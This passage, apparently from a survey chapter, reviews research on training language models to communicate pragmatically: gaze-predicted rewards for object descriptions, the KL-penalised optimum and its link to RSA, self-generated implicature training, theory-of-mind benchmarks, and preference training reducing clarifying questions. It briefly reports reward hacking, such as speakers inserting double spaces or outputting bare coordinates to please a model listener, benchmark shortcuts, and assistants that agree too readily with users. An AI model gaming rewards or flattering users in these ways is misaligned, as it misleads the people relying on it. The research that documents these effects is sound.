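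The reward comes from a second copy of Molmo, which Wright and Suhr trained to predict where a person would look after each word. They used 16,982 eye-tracking recordings of people who listened to a description and searched a photograph for the object. They shifted each word by 200 milliseconds to allow for hearing, then paired it with the last place the person's eyes rested before the next word, though some short words had no such place. The model learned to predict the next gaze point from the photograph, the words so far and the earlier gaze points. On recordings held back from training, its predicted path ended on the right object 84.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for an earlier gaze model.

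Everyone in the recordings found the object, so the gaze model had no examples of a listener who failed to find it. The model was also trained only on descriptions that people wrote, and it was more accurate on short descriptions than on long ones.

Wright and Suhr tried four ways of turning a predicted path into a reward for each word:

- Last point: every word earns 1 if the gaze ends inside the box, and 0 otherwise.
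- Any hit: every word earns 1 if the gaze enters the box at any time.
- Before first hit: words earn 1 up to the moment the gaze first enters the box, and later words earn 0. The marker that ends the description also earns 1.
- Distance shaping: each word earns the distance by which it brings the gaze closer to the box, divided by the starting distance. If d(t) is the distance after word t, the reward is [d(t−1) − d(t)] / d(0).

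In an invented example, the target is a mug and the speaker writes "red mug beside the tall lamp". The listener's gaze starts 10 units from the mug. It moves to a red book at "red", reaches the mug at "mug", and goes to the lamp at the last word.

| Word | Distance from mug | Last point | Any hit | Before first hit | Distance shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| mug | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
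| beside | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (end marker) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wright and Suhr rescaled the rewards in each batch to range from −1 to 1, so a reward of 0 in any of the first three columns would normally become a penalty.

Suppose there are two red mugs and the gaze reached the right one by luck. The before-first-hit reward trains the speaker to stop at "red mug", even though the other four words distinguish the two mugs. The last-point reward penalises the whole description because the listener checked the lamp last. If the gaze instead returns to the mug at the end marker, every word earns 1 under the last-point reward. Under distance shaping, "lamp" still loses 0.3 and the end marker gains 0.3, because the training update credits each word only with its own reward, even if the word helps the listener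 a moment later.

### What people made of the descriptions

For the human test, Wright and Suhr took 200 objects from each of four test sets. A speech synthesiser read each description aloud, and three people clicked on the object they thought it described. The description succeeded if at least two of them clicked inside the box around the described object. The comparison speakers trained with an ordinary Molmo listener that points at the described object. For rewards that need a path, this listener pointed again after each word.

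| Speaker | Words | Success with people | Seconds to find the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Gaze listener, last point | 11.0 | 77.7% | 8.3 |
| Gaze listener, any hit | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Gaze listener, before first hit | 4.2 | 73.3% | 4.9 |
| Gaze listener, distance shaping | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| Pointing listener, final success | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
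| Pointing listener, any hit | 24.4 | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| Pointing listener, before first hit | 2.0 | 66.8% | 4.0 |
| Pointing listener, distance shaping | 4.4 | 73.9% | 5.0 |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

In their abstract, Wright and Suhr report together that descriptions shortened from 15.4 to 4.0 words and success rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, but no single speaker achieved both. Distance shaping cut the length to 4.0 words and left success almost unchanged, while the any-hit reward raised success to 80.0% with descriptions of 9.5 words. Likewise, the speaker that reached 86.0% used 18.1 words, and the one that used 24.4 words reached 85.0%.

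The shorter descriptions saved listeners about three seconds per object. A person described one bowl as "bowl on bottom left". The untrained model wrote a sentence about the bowl's red border and brownish sauce before giving its location, while the speaker trained with distance shaping wrote "Bottom-left".

Most of that brevity seems to come from rewarding words separately, whether or not the listener models gaze. Distance shaping produced descriptions of about four words with either listener. Under the any-hit reward, which treats every word equally, descriptions were 9.5 words long with the gaze model and 24.4 with the pointing model. When Wright and Suhr trained a listener on the same recordings as the gaze model, but to predict only the final gaze point, the speaker's descriptions grew to more than 21 words, so the short human descriptions in those recordings probably don't explain the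 difference. Predicting a point for every word may itself discourage long descriptions, since the predicted gaze often left the target after finding it.

The experiment doesn't establish that a process reward is better than a success reward with a length penalty. Wright and Suhr trained one speaker on final success minus a small penalty per token. With another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, as the judge, this speaker succeeded 61.1% of the time with 9.5 words. The any-hit gaze speaker succeeded 51.8% of the time with 8.9 words under the same judge. The speaker with the length penalty wasn't tested with human listeners, so the most informative comparison is missing.

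The results could well have been different with people. Judged by Qwen, the before-first-hit gaze speaker had the best balance of success and length among the main reward-trained speakers, but people understood it slightly less often than untrained Molmo. Once its predicted gaze entered the box, it stayed there only 37% of the time, which fits the lucky hit in the mug example. The speaker trained on distance shaping with the pointing listener put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions, sometimes in the middle of a word, which affected the synthesised speech. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the target. A few descriptions from another speaker were just coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but a person can't.

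The distance-shaping speaker also learned to be brief, but not when to be brief. In scenes with several similar objects, people used 5.0 words on average and the speaker used 3.6. In scenes where the target stood alone, people used 1.4 and the speaker used 3.9. In the scenes with similar objects, the speaker's descriptions succeeded 64.3% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people's. A reward for getting closer doesn't reliably teach a speaker to say enough, which is the first half of Grice's maxim of Quantity.

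Fine-tuning on a small set of human-written descriptions worked better on this task than the gaze reward. Wright and Suhr fine-tuned Molmo on about 88 descriptions, and Qwen then found the target 60.3% of the time from descriptions averaging 3.3 words. No speaker trained with the gaze reward alone matched either figure, and further training on gaze made the fine-tuned model worse. The gaze reward also transferred poorly to two other models when the settings stayed the same. It is still appealing because people look around anyway while they listen, so a system that could see their eyes might collect the signal without asking them to do anything. The experiment didn't test this possibility because it used only predicted gaze.

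### The best policy under a KL penalty

Wright and Suhr used a KL penalty to keep each speaker near the original Molmo. When they removed it from the before-first-hit training, the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. With the penalty, the best possible policy is the original model's distribution multiplied by exp(R/β). The proof of this result also shows how closely reward training resembles RSA.

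Fix a context and write the objective as a sum over utterances:

J(π) = Σ π(u) R(u) − β Σ π(u) log [π(u) / π₀(u)]

Since R(u) equals β log exp(R(u)/β), both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(u) log [π(u) / (π₀(u) exp(R(u)/β))]

The expression π₀(u) exp(R(u)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all utterances. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution:

π*(u) = π₀(u) exp(R(u)/β) / Z

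Substituting Z · π*(u) into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can only improve the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief. The original model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to agents whose parameters cannot be accessed.

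The result describes where training would end if it converged. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out, an explicit penalty often makes little practical difference compared with stopping training early. The proof also assumes one reward for the whole utterance, but Wright and Suhr's update credits each token separately, so their speakers need not approach this optimum.

π* is exactly the RSA speaker's rule when R is log L0(m | u) − C(u), π₀ is uniform, and β = 1/α. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020) proved in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* that an RSA speaker maximises the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them, plus α times its expected utility. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, so this is the same objective. White and colleagues' loss has no entropy term, so its ideal speaker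 always gives the single best description, as the RSA speaker does when α is very large.

With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a description that always works gets only about 2.7 times the weight of one that never works, if the original model gave them equal probability. If the reward is instead the logarithm of the listener's probability, the description that never works gets no weight.

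### Is a reward model a listener?

The same formula led Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, to a reading of RLHF. A bounded pragmatic speaker has an intention z and a context c, and chooses its utterance by

S(u | z, c) ∝ S_base(u | z, c) · L(z | u, c)

The base speaker, S_base, proposes fluent and relevant utterances, so the speaker need not consider everything it could say. L, the speaker's model of the listener, gives the probability that the listener would recover z from u. Replacing S_base with the original language model and L with exp(R/β) gives π*. On Nguyen's reading, a model trained by RLHF therefore approximates a pragmatic speaker, and the reward model serves as its model of the listener.

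The algebra is correct, but it holds for any reward, including one for using long words. Whether exp(R/β) can be called a listener depends on where R came from. In White and colleagues' game, R came from a listener's probability of picking the target, whereas in RLHF it comes from people's preferences between replies, which doesn't make it a probability of being understood.

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Suppose reply B scores log 2 higher than reply A, and β = 1. Training then doubles B's weight relative to A's. That would be justified if a listener would understand A 40% of the time and B 80% of the time, but also if the listener would understand them 1% and 2% of the time. In the second case the speaker ought to try something else, perhaps a question, but the difference in scores is the same in both cases. Korbak and colleagues note that exp(R) can be a probability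 only if the reward is never positive. A developer could subtract a constant to ensure this without changing the best policy, but any large enough constant would work, so this requirement doesn't determine how likely the listener is to understand.

A listener's probabilities also have to sum to one, so a literal listener who hears "blue" can't give the blue square more probability without giving the blue circle less. A reward model's scores aren't constrained this way, so a warm, thorough-looking reply can score highly whichever of two things the user meant, without distinguishing between them. This seems the most serious weakness in the analogy, because the listener's purpose in RSA is to tell meanings apart.

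Nguyen acknowledges a related limit. The reward model scores utterances only against the intended meaning, so it can't show what a listener would infer instead. In his example, a writer whose summary gets 6 out of 10 can't tell from the score whether to shorten it or correct it.

He also objects that the reward predicts a person's immediate judgment, not what the person does next, which is the same problem as the driver's early thanks. A rater might prefer a reply because it agrees with them, and under exp(R/β) that would count as successful communication.

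*Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024) tested how well a language model matches an RSA speaker. In 2,940 games with seven pieces of furniture each, it compared the probabilities that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave to possible descriptions with RSA's scores. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.74 in the better version, but the scores themselves correlated at only about 0.30. The model tended to favor full literal descriptions over shorter ones that would have been enough. This suggests that we shouldn't expect such a model to choose words as RSA would. It doesn't refute Nguyen, whose result holds even when the listener is a poor one, and the study didn't compare the model before and after preference training.

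A richer model of the speaker may fit better. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) uses an account of polite speech in which speakers weigh being informative against social goals and how they come across. Preferences between replies plausibly reflect all three, and a single score doesn't separate them.

The analogy is still useful for finding out why a speaker fails. Nguyen describes a test in which the model drafts several replies and a person, instead of the reward model, ranks them. If the person's choice works much better than the model's, the listener part is at fault. If none of the drafts would work, the base speaker needs to change, because a better reward model could only choose among the same drafts. This test can miss the problem when there are several speakers. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) extends Nguyen's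 formula to three speakers who instruct one builder. Each message can be clear by itself while the three together repeat one another and leave out what the builder needs.

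## Implied meaning: rewarding the right interpretation

A reward can also train an agent as a listener, to work out what a person meant. In an example from PragMega, a test of implied meaning, Paul is running late for an interview. While cleaning his shoes, he tells his wife Jane that he wants to wear his blue shirt but that it is very creased. The correct answer is that Paul wants Jane to iron the shirt. One wrong option is that he is unhappy about the creases, which is presumably also true.

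The correct interpretation of a remark varies with context, culture and the individuals involved, as Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) note in *Understand the Implication*. If Jane had her arm in a sling, Paul would more likely be complaining. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a colleague about big plans for the weekend, and the colleague replies, "I have a number of things to do this weekend." The answer key marks this as a yes, though someone facing two days of errands might say the same. Only the colleague knows what was meant, and the colleague isn't available during training, so the reward has to come from an answer key or a model that acts as judge.

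### A model that writes its own problems

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to interpret implied meaning without any human-labelled training examples. The same language model writes the problems, solves them and judges the solutions. With Qwen3-14B, the procedure had five steps:

1. The model came up with 1,000 topics, such as healthy meal prep, and combined each with six kinds of pragmatic inference, including implicatures, indirect requests and metaphors. For each combination it wrote a scene, a question and a short answer.
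2. The model judged whether each of these 6,000 problems was clear and impossible to answer from the literal words alone. Park and colleagues ranked the problems by the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" and kept the top half.
3. The model solved the remaining 3,000 problems with instructions to consider what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. It judged 2,816 of its own answers correct.
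4. Park and colleagues trained the model on 2,759 of these solutions, including the reasoning. They removed the instructions, so that the model would learn to make the comparison unprompted.
5. They then used GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem. They dropped problems that the model already solved eight times out of eight, since equal scores give GRPO nothing to learn from.

The third step puts the RSA listener's reasoning about alternatives into words. If Paul had only wanted to explain a change of clothes, he could have said he would wear another shirt. Instead he told Jane which shirt he wanted and what was wrong with it, so he more likely wanted her to iron it.

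The reward in the last step is

R = R_format + 2 · R_answer

R_format is at most 1 and depends on whether the reasoning and the answer are in the right places. R_answer is 1 if an untrained copy of the model is confident that the answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted response gets a total reward of 1 if its answer is wrong and 3 if it is right. The reward does not penalize long reasoning, apart from a cap on length.

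This judge is fairly unreliable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 answers by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 80. Of the answers the judge accepted, 22% were ones the researchers had marked wrong or declined to mark. The judge also treats the reference answer as correct, so if the model wrote a reference that misinterprets its own scene, a later answer with the same misinterpretation gets full reward.

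The training still improved scores on four benchmarks that were not part of the procedure: PragMega, Ludwig, MetoQA and AltPrag. In Ludwig, the model decides whether an indirect reply means yes or no. In MetoQA, it might have to work out that "blue jacket" refers to a sailor. In AltPrag, it writes its own interpretation, which GPT-4.1 scores.

| Qwen3-14B | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA | AltPrag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
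| Before training | 81.66 | 82.67 | 71.77 | 7.78 |
| Same procedure, general instructions | 84.62 | 84.33 | 76.15 | 8.07 |
| Same procedure, counterfactual instructions | 85.80 | 86.50 | 80.31 | 8.14 |
| People | 86.37 | 86.20 | 80.00 | – |

The average gain on the first three benchmarks was 5.5 points. The second row gives results for a version whose step 3 instructions required pragmatic reasoning but not a comparison with alternatives. That version gained 3.0 points, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals helped most clearly on MetoQA. On PragMega and Ludwig they added only one or two points, too little to be sure of with tests of this size.

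The reward itself contributed even less. Over three training runs, the supervised stage raised the average by about 4.3 points and the reinforcement stage added about 0.7. With another model, Gemma-4-E4B, the gains were 3.3 and 2.0. Most of the improvement came from imitating good solutions, although the same judge had selected them.

Matching the human scores is also a more modest achievement than it sounds, because people agree with MetoQA's answer key only 80% of the time. The scores don't measure how well a model would understand a particular speaker, and Park and colleagues didn't test the trained models in conversation with people. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) provides some evidence about the reverse situation, in which a person interprets a machine. In that study, 114 people monitored simulated drones and understood shortened spoken alerts almost as reliably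 as full ones.

On PragMega, missed intentions fell from 40 to 22 and overly literal readings from 30 to 15, but errors from reading too much into weak cues didn't decrease. Comparing alternatives helps a model find a hidden meaning but doesn't establish that the context supports it. The remaining errors suggest that an agent could annoy users by treating every complaint as a request. Users could correct it in conversation, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) investigates whether agents can then drop the mistaken inference.

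### Learning from good and bad explanations

Sravanthi and colleagues added written reasoning to human-labeled yes-or-no questions with indirect answers, such as "Can birds fly?" in reply to "Can you make a cake?". GPT-4o-mini wrote explanations leading to the correct labels. When the researchers asked it to defend the wrong labels, it mostly kept arguing for the right ones, so a linguist wrote 50 templates of mistaken reasoning, for example dismissing the reply as irrelevant.

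They trained three small models in two ways. Supervised training used only the good explanations, while DPO set them against the bad ones. For comparison, they repeated both with the yes-or-no labels alone. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses:

| Model | Supervised, labels | Supervised, reasoning | DPO, labels | DPO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
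| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.79 | 82.29 | 67.92 | 81.85 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 71.38 | 78.40 | 80.81 | 82.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.24 | 93.30 | 88.50 | 84.17 |

Sravanthi and colleagues report that reasoning improved accuracy by an average of 11.12% over labels alone, but the individual results varied widely. The largest gain, 37.5 points, is partly due to a poor baseline, since supervised training on labels had left Llama worse than before training. Excluding that comparison, the average gain would be about 5.8 points. For Gemma, adding reasoning to DPO lowered the score.

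With reasoning included, supervised training beat DPO for two of the three models. The researchers suggest that DPO teaches a model to avoid the rejected text more than to produce the preferred text, and that long explanations make this worse. The data may also have contributed. The good explanations came from GPT-4o-mini and the bad ones from 50 templates, so a model could have learned to tell them apart by style.

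The content of the explanations did matter in supervised training. Replacing the good explanations with bad ones lowered F1 to as little as 2. Gemma also improved on related tasks outside its training, such as working out what an expression refers to. Park and colleagues' adaptation of the method to Qwen3 did less well. It raised scores on Ludwig, which had supplied some of the training questions, but lowered them on PragMega.

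### Questions a model can answer without thinking about minds

Questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, seem to offer a more objective check because a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. For example, if Jack saw beans in a crate and someone moved them after he left, he should think they are still in the crate. But a model may find the right answer without considering what Jack knows.

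Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* that a simple rule correctly answers 95% of the questions in Hi-ToM, a dataset with questions such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are. The rule is to give the object's location when the first person named in the question, here Nathan, left the scene. In ExploreToM, naming the only room in the story, or the one the story emphasises, correctly answers 98% of the questions about rooms.

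Questions about beliefs and locations are especially prone to shortcuts when a language model generated the dataset. An agent can answer them by state tracking alone, which means recording where things are and who saw them move. Questions about intentions are more robust because they need a further inference. Someone who moves bananas to another room may dislike them or want to keep them, and an agent can't tell which from the location alone.

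To find datasets without shortcuts, Zhong and colleagues showed a language model sample questions and had it propose simple rules for answering them. They turned each rule into a program and ran it on other questions. A dataset failed if any rule beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points, or if surface features, such as the length of an option, were too closely associated with the right answer. Four of eight datasets passed: OpenToM, ToMATO, MMToM and MuMA-ToM. These may still contain shortcuts, because the audit could miss any that the language model didn't propose.

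They then trained 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO. The reward was 1 point for the correct format and 1 for the correct answer.

| Training | OpenToM (stories) | ToMATO (conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 67.5 |
| Supervised, answers only | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Reward, without written reasoning | 78.7 | 87.1 |
| Reward, with written reasoning | 89.1 | 90.0 |

On the two datasets with video, the average rose from 74.8 with supervised training to 82.2 with the reward and reasoning. On OpenToM, small edits that reversed the answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike", lowered the reward-trained model's accuracy by 7.9 points and the supervised model's by 17.1.

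These results don't show that reinforcement learning is better than supervised training in general. Without written reasoning, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised training on both text datasets. Zhong and colleagues didn't test supervised training on written reasoning, because good explanations are expensive to collect. Sravanthi and colleagues' results, and the large contribution of PragReST's supervised stage, suggest that it would have been a much stronger baseline.

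On OpenToM, accuracy rose most on second-order questions, which ask what one person thinks about another's thoughts. It went from 77.3% to 87.7%, while first-order accuracy stayed at 95%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the reward helps more with mental states than with tracking. On ToMATO, it added 3.6 points for intentions and 1.3 for beliefs. But the largest single gain on OpenToM, 17 points, was on second-order questions about an object's exact location, which are tracking questions.

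Training on flawed data reversed the ranking. On ExploreToM, the model trained with reward and reasoning came last of the three trained versions, although all three scored between 94% and 97%. Their accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% before training to about 35% after.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Even a dataset without simple rules may let a model work backwards from the options. *Social-R1* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Grimmo, an underground robot that has never seen the sky or a human. Grimmo spins, and the narrator compares the movement to a dancer's. The question is what Grimmo is imitating, and the intended answer is a glowing mushroom. A model trained only on correct answers went straight to the options and leaned towards the dancer, even though Grimmo could not have seen one.

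Wu and colleagues added process rewards. GPT-4o checked whether the reasoning went from social cues to their interpretation, then to the person's goals and finally to an answer. A separate reward model, trained on comparisons made by OpenAI's o3, scored whether each step fitted the story. It agreed with human experts on 87.5% of 200 comparisons. A further term penalised reasoning that was repetitive, too short or too long, but it did not penalise the length of the text a user would read.

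Averaged over eight benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored 58.8% before training, 70.0% when the reward covered only the format and the answer, and 72.7% when process rewards were added. The smaller Qwen3-4B went from 58.2% to 63.3% and then 68.8%. The process rewards roughly doubled the smaller model's gain but added much less to the larger one's. Zhong and colleagues gained one or two points from a simpler process reward, given for correctly naming whose thoughts a question is about and whom those thoughts concern.

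### From naming a mental state to predicting what follows

An assistant that can tell a user is losing trust should also have some idea of what the user will do next. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tests these two abilities separately, using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and charity fundraising. In the first task, a model reads part of a conversation and chooses the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it gets only a profile of these six states and chooses which of four continuations fits. Guessing would give 25% accuracy on either task.

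| Model | Naming the state | Choosing the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of conversation. Most of the 14 models were good at naming states but scored near or below chance on continuations. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, averaging about 83%. Its reasoning also helped weaker models. Mistral 24B's score on counselling conversations rose from 5.9% to 60% when Yadav and colleagues gave it Gemini's reasoning with references to the options masked, but only to 7% with GPT-5's reasoning. The masked text still showed how Gemini had eliminated options, so it may have revealed some of the answers.

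The below-chance scores are a reason for caution. A model that couldn't use the profile should get about a quarter of the questions right, so something must have drawn these models towards the wrong options. GPT-4o had written those options to resemble the correct one closely. The professional checkers agreed least about the correct continuation, and Yadav and colleagues kept only about half of the items after removing disputed ones. A counsellor then answered 20 of the remaining items and got them all right, while a second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16. The counsellor's score is reassuring, but the sample is small and covers only one kind of conversation.

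GPT-5 also scored only 22.5% on a sample of 100 items when it had the full conversation as well as the profile, so its failure can't be due only to missing context. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it lacks the underlying ability, but results on SimpleToM, which tests predictions about behaviour in short stories, suggest otherwise. GPT-5's score rose from 73.6% to 99.2% in a run that Wu and colleagues label as adding the mental state. It can evidently use a mental state to predict behaviour when the alternatives are easier to tell apart.

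These scores are also dated, because Google withdrew the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and Yadav and colleagues tested its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on a side task about recognising when no continuation fits. They also did not test any model before and after training on mental states. Wu and colleagues did this with SimpleToM, which was not part of their training data. Qwen3-8B's score on SimpleToM rose from 61.8% to 94.3% after training with the simpler reward for format and correct answers, so the skill carried over, at least in short stories.

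## Ratings of single replies: fewer questions and more agreement

For most requests to an assistant, developers rely on ratings. A person or a reward model scores a single reply before anyone has acted on it. Rewards based on such ratings shaped the chat assistants now in wide use, and seem to be partly why those assistants tend to answer without asking clarifying questions and agree too readily with users.

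### How often people check, and how often models do

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three grounding acts:

- A clarification checks what the other person meant. When a student says she is the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, her teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- A follow-up question takes the meaning as understood and asks for more. Someone's friends are upset that they are leaving for a new job, and a supporter asks whether they are happy about the job.
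- An acknowledgement signals understanding and does nothing else, as in "I see".

A rough way to tell a follow-up from a clarification is to put "OK" in front of the question. A follow-up still sounds natural, while a clarification usually sounds odd.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and appeals for charity donations. For every message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message in that role. GPT-4 then labelled the human and model messages. Each model message had the same context as a human one, but nobody replied to it.

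On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied a lot. In emotional support, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11% of messages and people in 28%. In the English lessons, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.6% for GPT-3.5 and 12.0% for people. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in two of the three collections, but people rarely did either (0.3% to 3.8% of messages). The gap in acknowledgements depends partly on the definition, since a reply that opens with "I understand" and then gives advice doesn't count as one.

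Shaikh and colleagues also measured whether the model used these acts at the same points as people. They used Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 means agreement no better than chance and 100 means complete agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and roughly 0 for clarifications. Two therapists who independently continued 50 of the support conversations scored 36 for follow-ups, 29 for acknowledgements and 48 for clarifications, though the clarification score is based on only four examples. Even professionals often disagree about when to ask, so a reward for matching the timing of one transcript would be quite noisy.

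Telling GPT-3.5 to use these acts carefully, without overdoing it, raised the share of its messages with follow-up questions to 42%, 1.5 times the human rate. The researchers call the gain in agreement minimal, which seems too harsh for follow-ups, where kappa rose from 12 to 26. Agreement on clarifications didn't improve.

### What preference training changed

GPT-3.5-instruct, an older type of OpenAI model, asked follow-up questions about as often as people did, while GPT-4 and the ChatGPT version of GPT-3.5 asked less than half as many. Training on preferences might explain this, but OpenAI's training is private, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, first on example conversations and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of preferences. They also tested Llama 7B models trained on human preferences with either DPO or PPO (proximal policy optimisation),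 a common algorithm for RLHF.

The table shows the percentage of emotional-support messages containing each act, with kappa in brackets. The human kappas measure how well people agreed with one another.

| Speaker | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 (36.4) | 12.9 (30.1) | 3.1 (48.5) |
| Mistral, supervised | 20.0 (18.5) | 12.1 (26.9) | 0.5 (12.4) |
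| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0 (15.3) | 19.1 (19.3) | 0.9 (9.8) |
| Llama, supervised | 15.2 (19.1) | 16.7 (28.6) | 2.2 (14.4) |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2 (12.1) | 16.1 (18.2) | 2.1 (5.2) |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1 (13.2) | 14.1 (19.5) | 2.6 (6.5) |

Follow-up questions fell in all three comparisons, but the other acts did not consistently fall. Mistral's acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19% of messages, well above the human rate, and its clarifications doubled from almost nothing. DPO slightly increased Mistral's grounding acts overall, from 33% to 36% of messages. The paper's general conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts fits Llama but not Mistral.

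Agreement with people about timing fell in every case. For Mistral, these differences are within the margin of error, so the trend during training is better evidence. The researchers tested ten versions saved at regular intervals during DPO, and agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications. Supervised training had shown no such trend. They started DPO from the supervised version with the highest agreement, so some decline was likely anyway. But if that version's high agreement had been due to chance, agreement should have dropped at once instead of declining steadily.

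The preference data plausibly explains the drop in questions. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The replies with questions may have been worse in other ways, but DPO would still have trained the model to ask fewer questions.

With different pairs, DPO can improve how a model handles ambiguity. Ellinger and Groh (2025), in *It Depends*, wrote short conversations that mentioned, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, and then asked "Why can it fly?" Models often assumed one reading. The researchers built 1,388 pairs of replies, in which the rejected reply mishandled the ambiguity and the preferred one, in this example, named the helicopter and the owl and nothing else. Training Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs substantially improved its handling of such questions and also improved its results on a separate test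 of words with several meanings. The preferred replies could answer for both readings, so the training rewarded noticing the ambiguity more than asking about it.

### Assistants in use

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studies logs from Bing Chat and WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models. It reports that models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification and sixteen times less likely to follow up.

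Both figures compare assistants with the users in the same chats, who have a different role. For example, "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up, and users have far more reason than assistants to write it. For comparison, the researchers used MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant. Those human assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same as the models. Users in MultiWOZ asked 1.7 times as many follow-ups as assistants, a much smaller gap than in the chats with models. The tasks in the three collections differ, so neither comparison is exact.

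The follow-up work users had to do is more informative. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% with human assistants. In about 11% of WildChat sessions, the user began by repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. The models also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

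Misunderstandings also tended to recur. A WildChat user's opening turn had a 12% chance of signalling a misunderstanding, and after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but some requests are probably harder than others.

The researchers built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening prompts from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from a prompt alone how the user's next turn would go, and kept the prompts for which it was both confident and correct. The right response in the benchmark is a follow-up question if the user went on to ask for more, and a clarifying question if the user had to correct or clarify something. For the remaining prompts, the assistant should ask nothing.

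GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 25% and 27%, when guessing would give 33%. Across all the models tested, replies were right for 96% of prompts that needed no question and 2% of those that did. But the answer key is debatable. It counts "What causes tailbone pain?" as a prompt that needs clarification, although plenty of people who typed it would be happy with a list of causes.

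Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when given a prediction model's choice of question type. A model of the same type had selected the prompts, so the improvement partly reflects agreement between the two models.

These models are now old, and newer ones ask more questions. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), assistants averaged 24.2% on a test of asking clarifying questions, and 12 older models scored under 10%. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62% and 81%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% despite its low score on RIFTS, so the two benchmarks evidently reward different things. Its HumanAgencyBench score dropped with almost any addition to the prompt, including a word limit.

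A model with a higher benchmark score may still fail to check its understanding during a long task. *DigitalCoach* (2026) studied 36 live sessions in which models coached people in using software. Requests for information made up only 2% of the models' contributions. Instructions made up 63%, compared with 37% for human coaches. Much of the work of grounding fell to the learners, who knew least about the software. Questions made up 29% of their contributions, compared with 9% when the coach was human. Several learners had to describe their own progress because the models lost track of the screen, and the models didn't point out mistakes unless asked.

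### Why a guess outscores a question

One of the RIFTS prompts is "I need to remove a heart". Suppose, using invented numbers, that six out of ten people who write this want to delete a heart from a picture, and the other four want to take back a "like" in an app.

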